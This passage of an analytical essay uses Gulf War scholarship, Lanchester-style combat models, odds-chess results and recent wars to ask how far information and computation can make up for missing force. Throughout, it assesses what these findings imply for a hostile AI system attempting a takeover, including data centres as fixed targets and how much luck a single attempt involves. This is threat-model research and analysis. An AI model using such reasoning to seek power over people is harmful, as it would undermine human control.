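Biddle accepts that the conscripts at the border gave up easily, but not that the Guard did. At 73 Easting, American crews heard bullets hitting their vehicles and saw tank rounds land nearby. Some Guard infantry stayed hidden until the Americans had driven past, then fired anti-tank rockets at them from behind. The brigade counterattacked after dark, and one Iraqi battalion within earshot of the battle neither fled nor surrendered during a lull of several hours. Mueller allows that the Guard fought "a bit", but says three of its battles lasted 75, 22 and 40 minutes. These times don't show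 whether the Guard resisted, since a unit that fights back can still lose all its tanks in 40 minutes.

Mueller and Biddle each explain part of the result. Most Coalition troops never met anyone determined to shoot at them, which lowered the army's overall loss rate regardless of its equipment. But Mueller's argument does not explain 73 Easting or Medina Ridge, where Iraqis fought from prepared positions and hit almost nothing. Biddle's explanation fits those battles better, though the comparison with 1967 probably overstates the effect of technology and skill, because surrender accounts for some of the difference.

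### Whether technology or skill would have been enough

Four analysts criticised Biddle's article in the journal *International Security*, and he answered them in *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"* (1997). One of them, Daryl Press, argued that either the Coalition's technology or its skill alone would have been enough to produce a rout.

Press cited Burqan, where lightly equipped Marines repelled an Iraqi counterattack without loss, as an example of skill without advanced technology. Biddle replied that defenders have often repelled attacks with few losses, whereas most of the Coalition's fighting consisted of attacks on prepared positions, where attackers usually suffer heavy losses. The Marines also attacked such positions, but with Coalition aircraft overhead.

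Press cited the battle of Wadi al Batin as a case where technology was decisive without an advantage in skill. The Iraqis fought there at close range, as a well-hidden defender would, and he thought they failed because their guns could not penetrate the M1's armour. Biddle answered that fighting at short range did not make them skilled. At least 76 Iraqi T-72s, firing at close range from stationary positions at fully exposed targets, scored between 4 and 11 hits. They still knocked out four M1s, because a tank's side and rear armour is much thinner than its front. A skilled defender tries to shoot from the side, and in the Second World War 70 per cent of German hits on American Sherman tanks were on the sides or rear.

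Biddle has the stronger case on the facts. He was also right to complain that Press had changed the question from why losses were so low to why the Coalition won so easily. But both questions matter for judging power. Even if every Guard brigade had fought faultlessly, the Coalition would probably still have won, but with many more dead. A democracy may be unwilling to accept those deaths. The loss of 50 vehicles might matter little to an AI system fighting with machines it could replace, so a defence that only increases the attacker's losses would offer less protection against it.

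The military historian Trevor Dupuy thought skill mattered more than either of them did. Dupuy (1997) says in *Technology and the Human Factor in War* that without the air war the Americans would have needed more than four days on the ground and suffered more than their 285 casualties, but that the outcome would have been "hardly less one-sided". He recalls Rafael Eytan, the Israeli chief of staff, telling visiting American generals in 1982 that Israel would have beaten Syria just as badly if the two had swapped weapons. Biddle similarly suspects that Iraq's army would have done little better with American equipment.

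Dupuy's statistical evidence is less convincing than it looks. He estimates each side's strength from its numbers, weapons and position, compares this with how well it did, and attributes most of the difference to the quality of its people. Anything the estimate leaves out, such as surprise or luck, therefore also counts as human quality.

### What the bombing did

Thomas Keaney, who helped write the US Air Force's survey of the air war, gave more credit to the bombing. According to Biddle, Keaney argued that air attack had left the Iraqis unable to move, reinforce one another or coordinate, so the Coalition met only isolated pockets of resistance. Biddle replies that after the ground war began, the Iraqis moved roughly five divisions, with some 1,200 armoured vehicles, into the path of VII Corps. These units held a front of more than 80 kilometres, of which the Battle of 73 Easting involved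 only about 15. Guard bunkers were still well stocked with food, water and ammunition. The Iraqis had also fought little better against Iran in the 1980s, when they faced no serious threat from the air, so their poor skills predated the bombing.

Keaney also pointed out that even if the Iraqi brigade had stopped the cavalry regiment, the American divisions behind it would have overrun the brigade. Biddle replied that he was explaining casualties, not who won, and that a defence able to destroy 70 per cent of the leading unit would have hurt the next one too. His reply is sound, but in making it he accepts that the simulated American losses would not have changed the outcome of the war.

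In a later article, Press went further than Biddle and called air power's role insignificant. He argued that six weeks of bombing had not seriously damaged Iraqi movement, communications, supplies, morale or numbers. *Airpower in the Gulf War* (2007), a blogger's review of the article, finds his evidence inconclusive. The simulations also suggest that he understated air power's role. When the Americans had no thermal sights and the Iraqis made both mistakes, removing air supremacy raised American losses from 16 vehicles to 40.

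Air power seems to have helped at 73 Easting less by destroying tanks than by getting Iraqi crews into the habit of leaving their vehicles when they heard an explosion. This protected them from aircraft but left them helpless when tanks attacked. The same thing happened elsewhere. According to Biddle's 1996 article, the Marine Corps estimated that most of the Iraqi armoured vehicles destroyed on its front were empty at the time. Some of their crews had deserted, but in many battles American troops saw Iraqis running back to their vehicles.

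### Situation awareness

Among the critics, Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts gave the explanation closest to the idea that information decides wars. Watts had led the part of the Air Force's survey on operations and their effectiveness. They attributed the one-sided result to situation awareness, meaning knowledge of where both sides' forces are and what they are doing, and to Clausewitz's friction.

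Biddle objected that Mahnken and Watts had not explained how situation awareness produces victory or how anyone could measure it, so no result could count against their theory. He also thought their two examples weakened their case. At Khafji, a Saudi border town that Iraqi troops briefly occupied, and at Burqan, the Iraqis surprised the Coalition but still lost heavily. Mahnken and Watts could answer that the Coalition soon knew more than the Iraqis again, but nobody can check that without a measure of situation awareness. The two battles do suggest that a much stronger force can survive being surprised, whereas the Guard, which was much weaker, could not.

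Still, much of Biddle's own explanation is about information. The Americans could locate the Iraqi tanks by their sand piles, and thermal sights let them see the Iraqis first. The Iraqi outposts sent no warning, so the tank crews didn't know what was attacking them. Biddle accepts that seeing the battlefield accurately matters, and treats it as something that skilled people achieve with the right equipment. Better sensors helped the Americans so much partly because the Iraqis did so little to hide or keep watch. The Iraqis could have removed much of the American advantage by digging proper positions and sending a one-word message.

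Iraq's leaders made poor use of publicly available information. Mueller describes how newspapers and television discussed the likely sweep around the Iraqi flank. In its issue of 11 February 1991, nearly two weeks before the ground attack, *Newsweek* printed a map so close to the real plan that the American commander, Norman Schwarzkopf, thought it had published his whole battle plan. The Iraqis still left the flank open. They may have assumed that an army would get lost in that desert, although truckers and boaters in the West were already using satellite navigation. Better sensors would not have solved this problem, because Iraq's leaders failed to act on information that was already available to them.

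The Coalition was also badly wrong about its enemy, and it fell far short of "dominant battlespace knowledge". Its intelligence estimate of Iraqi strength was 545,000, more than 60 per cent above the Air Force survey's maximum of 336,000. The Coalition could find tanks in a sandstorm, but it did not foresee that so many Iraqis would refuse to fight, and it sometimes could not recognise its own forces. *Lessons of the Gulf War* (Rochlin and Demchak, 1991) reports that satellites mistook a flight of American B-52 bombers for a barrage of Iraqi missiles, and that radar aircraft had to stop allied fighters from attacking their own returning bombers.

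The Coalition's information came from equipment that needed a huge amount of support. Rochlin and Demchak argue that the technology worked because Iraq left the Coalition alone for nearly six months to set it up. Technicians needed that time to turn terrain data into digital maps for the guidance computers of Tomahawk cruise missiles. After some crashed over flat sand while wearing night-vision goggles, helicopter pilots stopped flying at night until they had worked out new procedures. The Army stripped its units in Germany and the United States of spare parts and specialists, and teams of civilian experts flew in to diagnose faults and sometimes design new parts. A raid by a dozen F-16 fighter-bombers could need up to eight electronic-warfare aircraft to protect it.

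Rochlin and Demchak wrote only weeks after the ceasefire, when evidence about the weapons' performance was still coming in, but their argument depends more on how long the preparations took. Much of the repair work took place at sprawling bases in Saudi Arabia that they thought were quite vulnerable to an Iraqi attack. Few of these arrangements would have been in place if the fighting had started in August 1990.

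## How far information can replace force: combat models and games

In the Gulf War the better-informed side was also the stronger one, so the war can't show whether a weaker army could have won through information alone. Simple equations of combat can at least give an estimate of how much weaker a better-informed army could be and still win.

### When both sides can see

The British engineer Frederick Lanchester published the best-known equations in 1916. Take two forces of G and R soldiers who can see and shoot at one another. If each soldier in the first force puts g enemies out of action per minute, and each soldier in the second puts out a, the forces shrink at these rates:

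dR/dt = −gG

dG/dt = −aR

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that gG² − aR² stays the same throughout the battle, so the first force wins if gG² is larger than aR² at the start. Under this result, called the square law, doubling the effectiveness of each soldier doubles an army's strength, but doubling the number of soldiers quadruples it, because a larger army fires more shots and has more people to lose.

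Lanchester's square law assumes that everyone fights at once, aims at a target, knows when they have hit it, and quickly finds another (Atkinson, Kress and MacKay, 2021, *Targeting, Deployment, and Loss-Tolerance in Lanchester Engagements*). Under these assumptions, 1,000 soldiers would beat 100 equally effective ones with about 995 left, since √(1,000² − 100²) ≈ 995. To break even, each soldier on the smaller side would have to be 100 times as effective as each opponent.

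### Seeing without being seen

In 1962 the analyst S. J. Deitchman changed one of the two equations to describe an ambush. The first force is now hidden and still aims at the second. The second force cannot see anyone, so it fires into the area where it thinks the enemy is, and its chance of hitting somebody depends on how many people are there:

dR/dt = −gG

dG/dt = −rRG

Here r is the fraction of the hidden force that one visible soldier puts out of action per minute. It equals the soldier's rate of fire times the ground each shot covers, divided by the size of the area.

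Dividing the second equation by the first gives dG/dR = rR/g, or g dG = rR dR. Integrating from the start of the fight until the visible force is gone gives g(G₀ − G) = rR₀²/2, where G₀ and R₀ are the starting sizes and G is the number of hidden fighters still alive. Some of them survive, and so win, if

G₀ > rR₀² / 2g

Suppose there are 1,000 visible soldiers, g is 0.01 and r is 0.000002. Each hidden fighter hits one soldier every 100 minutes. The value of r corresponds to each soldier firing one shot a minute, covering two square metres, into an area of one square kilometre. The break-even size of the hidden force is 0.000002 × 1,000² / (2 × 0.01) = 100, so invisibility offsets a ten-to-one disadvantage in numbers. At the start, the 100 hidden fighters hit one soldier a minute, while the 1,000 soldiers, firing blindly, hit one hidden fighter about every five minutes. The soldiers' fire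 also gets less effective as the fight goes on, because fewer hidden fighters are left in the same area.

Against 2,000 soldiers, the hidden side needs 400 fighters to break even, so the same invisibility offsets odds of only five to one. Against 10,000 soldiers it needs 10,000 fighters, and hiding gives no advantage because the visible army fires so much that it no longer needs to aim. Hiding helps more if the hidden side spreads out. Over four square kilometres, r falls to a quarter of its value and 25 fighters could match 1,000 soldiers, provided they could still see and hit the soldiers from their dispersed positions.

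Hidden fighters also need weapons. As g approaches zero, the break-even size grows without limit, so a force that sees everything but can't hurt anyone never wins. The same would be true of an AI system with excellent sensors and no weapons.

The advantage disappears if the other side hides too. When both forces fire blindly and are equally effective, they lose people at the same rate, so 1,000 soldiers again beat 100, but they lose 100 people instead of the five they would have lost in the open. A weaker force therefore does better when both sides are blind than when both can see. Atkinson and colleagues find a related effect. Terrain that keeps one side from using all its troops handicaps that side less if neither side can tell which of its targets are already dead.

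In *A Lanchester Model of Guerrilla Warfare*, Deitchman concluded that guerrillas could defeat regular troops who outnumbered them and had better weapons. The regulars could respond by changing their weapons, their tactics and the size of the groups they sent out. But he thought they would find it extremely difficult to do without the large numerical superiority that successful defenders had needed in recent guerrilla wars.

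### What partial information is worth

Real armies can usually see some of the enemy. In a 2014 extension of Deitchman's model, Kress and MacKay assumed that a force aims some of its fire at live targets and spreads the rest at random. In the example above, suppose the visible soldiers shoot as well as the hidden ones whenever they have a target. If they aim one shot in ten at a real fighter, the hidden side needs about 380 people to break even instead of 100. It needs about 740 if they aim half their shots and 1,000 if they aim all of them. Aiming the first tenth of their shots therefore raises the number needed by about 280, slightly more than the 260 added by going from half to all.

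Atkinson and colleagues compare information about targets with extra firepower. In their basic case, a force knows where the enemy's positions are but not which ones it has already destroyed, and this alone halves its effectiveness. It could make up for that by doubling its rate of kills or bringing 41 per cent more soldiers. With nine decoys for every real target, it would need twenty times the rate of kills.

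In the model without decoys, a commander should usually prefer more soldiers to better information. Having ten per cent more soldiers helps more than correctly aiming a further ten per cent of the fire, unless the force was correctly aiming less than about 3 per cent of it to begin with, or less than 15 per cent for deadlier weapons. Better sensors therefore help most when a side sees very little. An AI system that saw the battlefield perfectly would gain a great deal against people who had been relying on hiding, but less against opponents who already saw the battlefield fairly well.

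The enemy can also respond to what a force knows. *Confronting Entrenched Insurgents* (Kaplan, Kress and Szechtman, 2009) models a government that attacks insurgents in several towns. The insurgents do best to gather in one place if the government knows exactly where they are within each town, but they generally do best to spread out if it doesn't. Spreading out increases the total number of soldiers the government needs. In the simplest version of the model, cutting the chance that a shot hits an insurgent to a quarter of its original value doubles the number of soldiers needed.

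Their equations also show why a commander would want more than the minimum force. If a town takes at least 100 soldiers to capture, a force of 101 would win but lose 87, a force of 125 would lose 50, and a force of 200 would lose 27. A commander can therefore reduce losses either with information that lowers the minimum or with reinforcements.

A government that fires on insurgents without good information can strengthen them. In another 2009 model, by Kress and Szechtman, fire that misses the insurgents harms bystanders and can drive some of them to join the insurgency. *The planar Lanchester model of insurgent warfare* (Aghaieebeiklavasani and Rokni Lamouki, 2025) extends this idea and finds conditions under which a government loses because it increases its firepower.

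### How well the equations fit real battles

Analysts have tested Lanchester's laws of combat on daily records from Kursk in 1943 and the Ardennes in 1944–45, and none of the basic laws describes either battle well. One reason is that armies often can't use all their troops at once. Atkinson and colleagues give the example of Ein-A-Tinna in 1982, where six Syrian tanks beat 30 Israeli ones because the terrain forced the Israelis into a single column, and only the tank at the front could fight.

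The equations also assume a fight to the last soldier. Deitchman's answer changes a lot if soldiers instead retreat at Chenoweth and colleagues' median loss of 14 per cent. If the 1,000 visible soldiers retreat at that point and the hidden fighters never retreat, 27 hidden fighters are enough. If both sides retreat at 14 per cent, the hidden side needs about 186. A force of machines that never retreated would therefore have an advantage here that doesn't come from better information.

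Deitchman's model also assumes that hidden fighters stay hidden however often they shoot, but real gunfire gives away a position. The equations are therefore more useful for showing which factors matter, and in which direction, than for predicting a winner. The ten-to-one figure in particular comes from the values chosen for g and r.

### Chess with missing pieces

In these models one side sees more than the other, but in chess both players see the whole board, so chess isolates the effect of computation. Yudkowsky and Soares compared a superintelligence to a chess program but left open how much skill is needed to make up for starting with less. People have since tested this in chess by having a strong engine play without one of its pieces.

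Most of the recent results come from versions of the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero that volunteers have adapted for such "odds" games. Players' ratings help in interpreting these results. A player normally needs a rating of 2500 to become a grandmaster, the best humans are rated around 2800, and a player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76 per cent of the points.

The adapted engine improved quickly. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) reports that an early version, playing without a knight, lost to the grandmaster David Navara in March 2024. By December the team had trained a neural network specifically for odds games, and the engine beat Awonder Liang, whose rating was almost identical to Navara's. Leela Chess Zero's *fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports that the new network won 14 games, drew two and lost two in an unofficial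 match against another grandmaster, Aleksandr Lenderman. The best earlier engine at this handicap, Komodo Dragon, had won three games, drawn eight and lost ten against grandmasters.

Benjamin, a former US champion then rated 2473, did better in January 2025 by playing slowly. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who helps run the bots, and Blass (2025) discuss that match in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*. Kaufman also mentions that Fabiano Caruana, then second in the world, had just lost heavily to the same bot at blitz (a few minutes per player for the whole game). *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025) gives Hikaru Nakamura's results. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) covers the larger slow event, and its *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) gives the newest result.

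| Date | Engine's handicap | Opponent | Pace | Score (engine first) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Knight | Navara | Fast | 3–7 |
| December 2024 | Knight | Liang | Fast | 9.5–4.5 |
| January 2025 | Knight | Benjamin | Slow | 3.5–4.5 |
| January 2025 | Knight | Caruana | Blitz | 8.5–0.5 |
| 2025 | Knight | Nakamura | Blitz | 14–2 |
| Mid-2025 | Rook | Nakamura | Blitz | 9.5–4.5 |
| February–December 2025 | Rook | Grandmasters in the world top 50 | Blitz | 44.5–14.5 |
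| November 2025 | Rook | Players with an average rating of 2166 | Slow | 22–9 |
| March 2026 | Queen, in return for a knight | Jeffery Xiong | Blitz | 14–20 |

Xiong, who is rated over 2700 at blitz, was the only player to finish ahead in the March 2026 challenge. Several other grandmasters and nine international masters (the title below grandmaster) failed. The engine began in a position that a player would normally resign, but beating it still took more than 70 moves on average. It tended to keep the position closed, so its opponent had to give back some material to make progress.

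These results show that superior computation can make up for some missing force. By the usual count (pawn 1, knight and bishop 3, rook 5, queen 9), each side begins with 39 points besides the king. An engine without a knight has 36, or 92 per cent of its opponent's force, and an engine without a rook has 87 per cent. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that in slow games its engine is an even match for a player rated about 2600 when it starts without a knight, and about 2400 when it starts without a rook. The best humans should therefore beat it in slow games if it gives up a knight. The count understates the handicap, since a missing knight almost always decides a game between equally strong masters. Even so, an AI that began with no army would face a much larger shortage.

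Much of the engine's success comes from its opponents having little time to think. At rook odds it performed like a player rated 2909 in blitz, but like one rated 2321 when its opponents had 90 minutes or more. Many of the slow players were teenagers who were probably better than their ratings, so the true gap may be smaller. In the slow games the engine still moved at blitz speed and played up to 12 games at once. It won by keeping the position complicated until its opponent made a mistake. Everyone who beat it at rook odds scored at least 97 per cent for accuracy, as measured by another engine. A survey of blitz games at queen odds in Kaufman's *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators* found that moving first was worth 160 rating points to the engine.

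Past a certain point, more computation helped only if the engine also had a reasonable model of human error. *Search-contempt* (2025) reports that earlier versions played better at odds as they examined more positions, but with still more positions they began to play like the strongest ordinary engines, which are worse at odds because they choose moves as if the opponent will find the best reply. Changing the search to allow for a more fallible opponent removed the problem and added 150 rating points against humans.

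A weaker player can close much of the gap with a little help. In *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (2026), two equal programs of club-player strength play each other, and one can use a few moves from a strong engine. The assisted program scores about 84 per cent with three well-timed engine moves a game and about 91 per cent with four. Humans would gain somewhat less because they are worse at turning a good position into a win. People facing a hostile AI might need trustworthy AI advice only at the most important moments, if they could recognise those moments.

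### Hidden cards and fixed rules

AI programs can play at a superhuman level even when some information is hidden from them. In 2017 the poker program Libratus beat four leading professionals over 120,000 hands of two-player hold'em, and in 2022 DeepMind's DeepNash won 84 per cent of its ranked matches against expert players at Stratego, a war game in which each side's pieces are hidden from the other. Neither program could see more than its opponents, so both won by guessing and bluffing better. Luck decides many individual hands of poker, but Libratus played enough of them for skill to outweigh it. An AI attempting a takeover might get only one try, so luck could decide the outcome.

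All these games have fixed rules, which exclude actions that could help either side. A chess engine can't build new pieces or recruit its opponent's, and its opponent can't ask a friend for help or unplug the computer.

Games also allow a lot of practice. By December 2025, people had played more than a million games against the odds bots, and the volunteers kept adjusting the bots between matches. A takeover plan, like the nuclear first strike that Fearon discusses, would allow far less practice.

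## Do better sensors and faster targeting win wars

In Deitchman's model, a small hidden force can beat a much larger one, but only while it stays hidden, so better sensors should end its advantage. Since 1999 the United States and its allies have fought several wars with far better sensors than their opponents had. Those wars show how well a weaker force can still hide and how much it gains by hiding.

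### Kosovo, 1999

In March 1999 NATO began bombing Serbia over its treatment of the Albanian majority in Kosovo. NATO's leaders had authorised three nights of strikes. Serbian forces responded by driving hundreds of thousands of Kosovar Albanians from their homes, and the bombing lasted 78 days, without a ground invasion.

In Kosovo, NATO's radar aircraft could detect moving vehicles, its Predator drones sent live video to headquarters, and NATO lost only two aircraft to enemy fire. But its pilots generally stayed at medium altitude to avoid missiles and guns, the weather was good on only 21 of the campaign's 78 days, and the Serbs could hide tanks in the woods and villages.

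In *Attacking Fielded Forces*, Phil Haun (2019), who flew 28 missions over Kosovo in an A-10 ground-attack aircraft, recalls that the same tactics rarely worked for more than a few days. The Serbs moved at night or under cloud, drove civilian cars that NATO's rules forbade pilots to attack, and put out more and more decoys. Haun attacked a moving vehicle only once, on 8 April. A radar aircraft first reported a convoy of 50 vehicles that day, which turned out to be refugees. Its crew then passed on a Predator drone's sighting of some armoured vehicles, and Haun destroyed a self-propelled gun (artillery on tracks). The radar had correctly detected movement both times, but someone had to look at the vehicles to identify them.

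NATO lowered its estimate of the damage after the war. *Nato hits were only a tenth of those claimed, says US air force* (Dejevsky, 2000) gives the American commanders' first claims, and Hansard (2000), the record of the British Parliament, gives the later figures.

| | First US claim | NATO assessment, September 1999 | Wrecks found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks and self-propelled guns | About 120 | 93 | 26 |
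| Armoured personnel carriers | About 220 | 153 | 12 |

NATO's investigators looked into 181 reported strikes on tanks and self-propelled guns. According to The Independent, they found 26 wrecks and had evidence from several sources for another 67 hits. Nineteen reports were duplicates, nine were of strikes on decoys, and the investigators could not confirm the other 60.

The dispute is mostly about those 67 hits without a wreck. *Newsweek* reported that NATO had destroyed only 14 tanks, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Newsweek and the 14 Tanks* objected that *Newsweek* had used a working draft. But Hansard's 26 wrecks were 14 tanks and 12 self-propelled guns, so the two sides agree about the tanks that investigators found. NATO said the Serbs had towed away the rest, as any army would. In 2010, Haun returned to six of the places he had attacked, and villagers told him that the Serbs or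 NATO's peacekeepers had removed some of the vehicles he hit.

However, one team of investigators found no drag marks, and Yugoslavia declared only nine fewer tanks under an arms-control agreement, a drop from 1,025 to 1,016. That figure is weak evidence by itself, because a government has reasons to hide its losses. Still, most of the evidence suggests the damage was modest.

Haun thinks air strikes should be judged by whether the enemy can still carry out its plan, rather than by how many tanks they destroy. If pilots frighten the enemy into hiding its tanks, they will have few to hit, so a low count could mean that the strikes are working. The strikes on Serbian troops also failed by Haun's test. The soldiers left their tanks under cover and went on expelling people, using rifles and confiscated cars. They could scatter because no NATO army was about to attack them. An invasion would have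 forced them to gather in defensible positions, where aircraft could have found them more easily.

Kosovo is a poor test of precision weapons, however. According to a letter in Air & Space Forces Magazine, only 40 of the 956 munitions NATO used against tanks were precision-guided.

NATO did eventually get what it wanted. Haun attributes the Serbian withdrawal to the threat of more strikes on Serbia's economy, pressure from Russia, and President Slobodan Milosevic's wish to stay in power. In late May, attacks on the electricity supply left most of Serbia without power for days. Power stations can't be hidden or moved, and NATO hardly needed advanced sensors to find them. An AI system's data centres can't be moved either, so they would be among the easier targets in a war.

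### Afghanistan, 2001–02

The Taliban were easy to find when the United States attacked Afghanistan in October 2001. They often dug in along ridge tops, where they stood out against the sky, and at one site American special forces spotted their positions from 8 to 10 kilometres away. Two weeks later, Taliban troops who had seen the bombing were using camouflage and overhead cover. By December, al-Qaeda fighters were hiding in drainage culverts and burned-out vehicles beside a highway, and nobody detected them until they opened fire.

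Operation Anaconda, in March 2002, was an attempt to clear the Shah-i-Kot valley of al-Qaeda and Taliban fighters who had survived earlier battles. The Americans first searched an area about ten kilometres square with every surveillance system they could get, but found fewer than half of the al-Qaeda positions that the fighting later revealed. The U.S. Air Force's *Operation Anaconda An Air Power Perspective* (2005) reports that estimates of enemy numbers ranged from 168 to more than 1,000, and nobody resolved the difference before the attack. The operation's commander, Franklin Hagenbeck, later told Air & Space Forces Magazine that only about half of the intelligence had been right. It was wrong about many of the enemy's locations and, more importantly, about whether the enemy would stay and fight.

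The fighters used cheap methods to avoid detection. They hid positions from above under overhanging rock, and one such position is invisible even in a photograph taken from almost point-blank range. From a distance, small groups of men in herdsmen's robes looked like herdsmen. The fighters also sent messages by runner, so eavesdroppers had nothing to intercept.

American troops landed by helicopter below these positions and came under fire almost immediately. In the first three days, aircraft dropped 751 bombs on the valley, about two-thirds of them precision-guided. They dropped another 667 in the two days before the Americans took their last objectives on 10 March. Eight Americans died in the operation and 80 were wounded. The Air Force counts the battle as a success.

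Sensors were much more useful once the enemy moved. On 5 March a Predator spotted vehicles and fighters in a ravine, and after several hours of air attacks a controller on the ground reported hitting 200 to 300 people in the open. But the Americans found most of the hidden positions by advancing until the enemy shot at them. Searching this way risks soldiers' lives. A commander with plenty of cheap robots, whether a person or an AI system, could do it with little concern for losses.

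### Iraq, 2003

In the March 2003 invasion of Iraq, American headquarters had 42 times as much communications bandwidth as in the 1991 Gulf War. MIT Technology Review's *How Technology Failed in Iraq* (2004) describes how little this helped Lieutenant Colonel Ernest Marcone, whose battalion captured a bridge over the Euphrates near Baghdad on 2 April. Nobody could tell him what was defending it. That night he received one useful warning, that a single Iraqi brigade was coming, but three brigades attacked at 3 a.m. They had done nothing special to conceal their attack. They had 25 to 30 tanks, 70 to 80 armoured carriers and between 5,000 and 10,000 soldiers, while Marcone had 30 tanks, 14 lighter armoured vehicles and 1,000 soldiers.

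Headquarters had good information about the war but could not pass it on. The main data network relied on relay antennas that worked only when stationary, and the army was moving fast. One brigade's computers locked up for 10 to 12 hours at a time. In Qatar and Kuwait, staff received so much data that they sometimes had to stop accepting it. Three times, enemy forces attacked American vehicles that had stopped to download intelligence.

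Marcone's battalion still won easily, even though the enemy had better information. It won because of its training, firepower, equipment and air support, and because of Iraqi incompetence.

Defenders of the new methods blamed the army's hierarchy, which sent data up to headquarters and orders back down. They pointed to Afghanistan in late 2001, where small special forces teams shared a web page. When a pilot noticed lights in the mountains one night, a nearby team identified them as a Taliban convoy, and an aircraft bombed it within minutes. This defence is fair, and it matters for AI because copies of one system could probably share information more easily than army staffs do, though they would still need working radio links. But networking could not have helped at Anaconda, where nobody had seen the hidden positions.

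Biddle doubts that speed, precision and situation awareness alone explain why the Coalition had so few casualties in the invasion of Iraq. After 176 interviews with participants on both sides, he concluded that Iraqi weaknesses may have been just as necessary. Much of the regular army did not want to fight. One battalion of 520 men was down to 150 when its commander surrendered, and desertions had started before the air war. Many of the irregulars who did fight attacked American armour across open ground.

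The Iraqis also knew roughly where the Coalition was, thanks to a primitive network of observers. Men in civilian clothes walked up to American columns, counted the vehicles and walked away, and couriers or mobile phones carried the news to Baghdad. Using these reports and some guesswork from the map, Iraq moved parts of four Republican Guard divisions into the Coalition's path. Those units still lost, because knowing where the enemy was did not make up for poor marksmanship and badly prepared positions.

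Biddle acknowledges that he could find no Iraqi unit that used cover well, so the war provides no direct evidence of what a skilled defence would have done. He relies instead on other cases, such as al-Qaeda in Afghanistan and a series of exercises in California in which US Marines took about 100 simulated casualties defeating 160 defenders in a mock town.

### Ukraine and the contest between hiding and finding

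In all these wars, one side had most of the sensors. But in Ukraine both armies watch the front with drones, so that war is better evidence about whether forces can still hide than about how much a one-sided advantage in sensors helps.

Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022), in *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War*, see air warfare as a lasting competition between hiders and finders, in which each side tries to detect the other while limiting its own exposure. A side that fails to master both skills suffers heavily. They tested the idea on wars in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh between 2011 and 2021, and concluded that drones do not produce revolutionary effects by themselves. People who hold the opposite view most often cite Azerbaijan's victory over Armenia in Nagorno-Karabakh. *The Illusion of Transparency*, an article about surveillance in war, replies that Türkiye had given Azerbaijan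 training, intelligence and help with assessing damage as well as equipment.

Biddle (2023) makes a similar argument about Ukraine in *Back In the Trenches*. He thinks the tools, though sometimes new, have mostly produced familiar results because both armies have adapted. According to the Saltzman Institute of War and Peace Studies' summary, *Stephen Biddle in Foreign Affairs*, he attributes the failure of Ukraine's summer 2023 offensive to Russia's deep defence, of a kind that attackers have always found hard to break through.

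Later evidence fits both arguments less well. *Ukraine's drone war is also being waged on the ground* (2025) reports that moving near the front was becoming more dangerous for Ukrainian soldiers, mainly because Russia was using more aerial drones. So Ukrainians in underground bunkers were steering wheeled and tracked robots that carried food and ammunition to the front and brought back the wounded. These robots were rarer and more expensive than aerial drones, but both armies' skill at hiding was evidently no longer enough to protect soldiers on some routine trips.

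Biddle's modern system needs small groups to dash between pieces of cover and reserves to arrive in time. Soldiers who can hide only by staying in a bunker can't do either, but they can still hold ground. Constant surveillance on both sides therefore probably helps the defender, who has less need to move. The war so far is evidence that drones have made attacking and supplying an army harder, but not that the side with better sensors can overrun the other.

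The supply robots show that an army can also respond to better sensors by sending machines it is willing to lose, an option left out when war is described as a contest between hiders and finders. The outcome then depends partly on how many machines each side can build, so an AI system would gain little from this approach unless it controlled factories.

An army in plain view can still hide its purpose. In August 2024 Ukraine invaded Russia's Kursk region. According to *The Illusion of Transparency*, Russia had plenty of data about the Ukrainian forces but misunderstood what they were there to do. The operation tied down Russian troops for months, and about 12,000 North Korean soldiers came to help Russia. The article gives few details of what Russian commanders saw beforehand, so it is hard to tell whether they misread good information or never received it. Marcone's experience in Iraq shows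 how easily good information can fail to reach a commander.

### Iran, 2026

The war on Iran is the biggest test so far of AI in targeting. The United States and Israel attacked on 28 February 2026. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that Maven, an AI-enabled system from the software company Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children.

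The cause is still disputed. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Dario Amodei said a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude played in the strike.

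These accounts could all be true at once. Software can work as its makers intended and still pass on an old record, and an officer can make the final decision by approving whatever the software proposes. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) describes the general problem that AI systems increasingly filter the information that reaches commanders and determine which options they see, so commanders judge the system's priorities more than the situation itself.

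Speed makes old information more dangerous. If one entry in 500 on a target list is badly out of date, a force that strikes ten targets a day will hit such an entry about once every seven weeks, which leaves time to investigate and correct the list. A force that strikes 1,000 a day will hit about two on the first day. The error rate is the same, but the faster force does more harm before anyone can learn from the mistakes. If the officials are right about Minab, the problem was old information rather than a hidden target. The school was in a fixed place, and somebody could have checked it again.

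An attacker that cared little about killing civilians would worry less about targeting errors, but it would still waste weapons on the wrong places. Checking targets would also still take time, unless the attacker could collect new observations as fast as it made decisions.

The campaign showed that AI can help a powerful air force attack a very large number of targets quickly. But the total of more than 13,000 targets doesn't show whether the United States achieved its political aims, which depended on what Iran's rulers would concede and what Iranians would do if their rulers fell. Iran could also attack targets that can't be hidden, such as data centres. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) cites Iran's targeting of data centres with drones as an example of how one country can directly weaken another's AI.

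### Beating an army and governing a country

Iraq shows that destroying a government can be much easier than replacing it. According to the Hoover Institution, four American and British divisions with precision weapons were enough to crush the Iraqi army and Saddam Hussein's regime within weeks. Looting and rioting followed, and the occupiers struggled to set up a stable government that Iraqis would support. By late 2004, homemade bombs aimed at passing vehicles were a leading cause of death among American soldiers in Iraq, according to MIT Technology Review.

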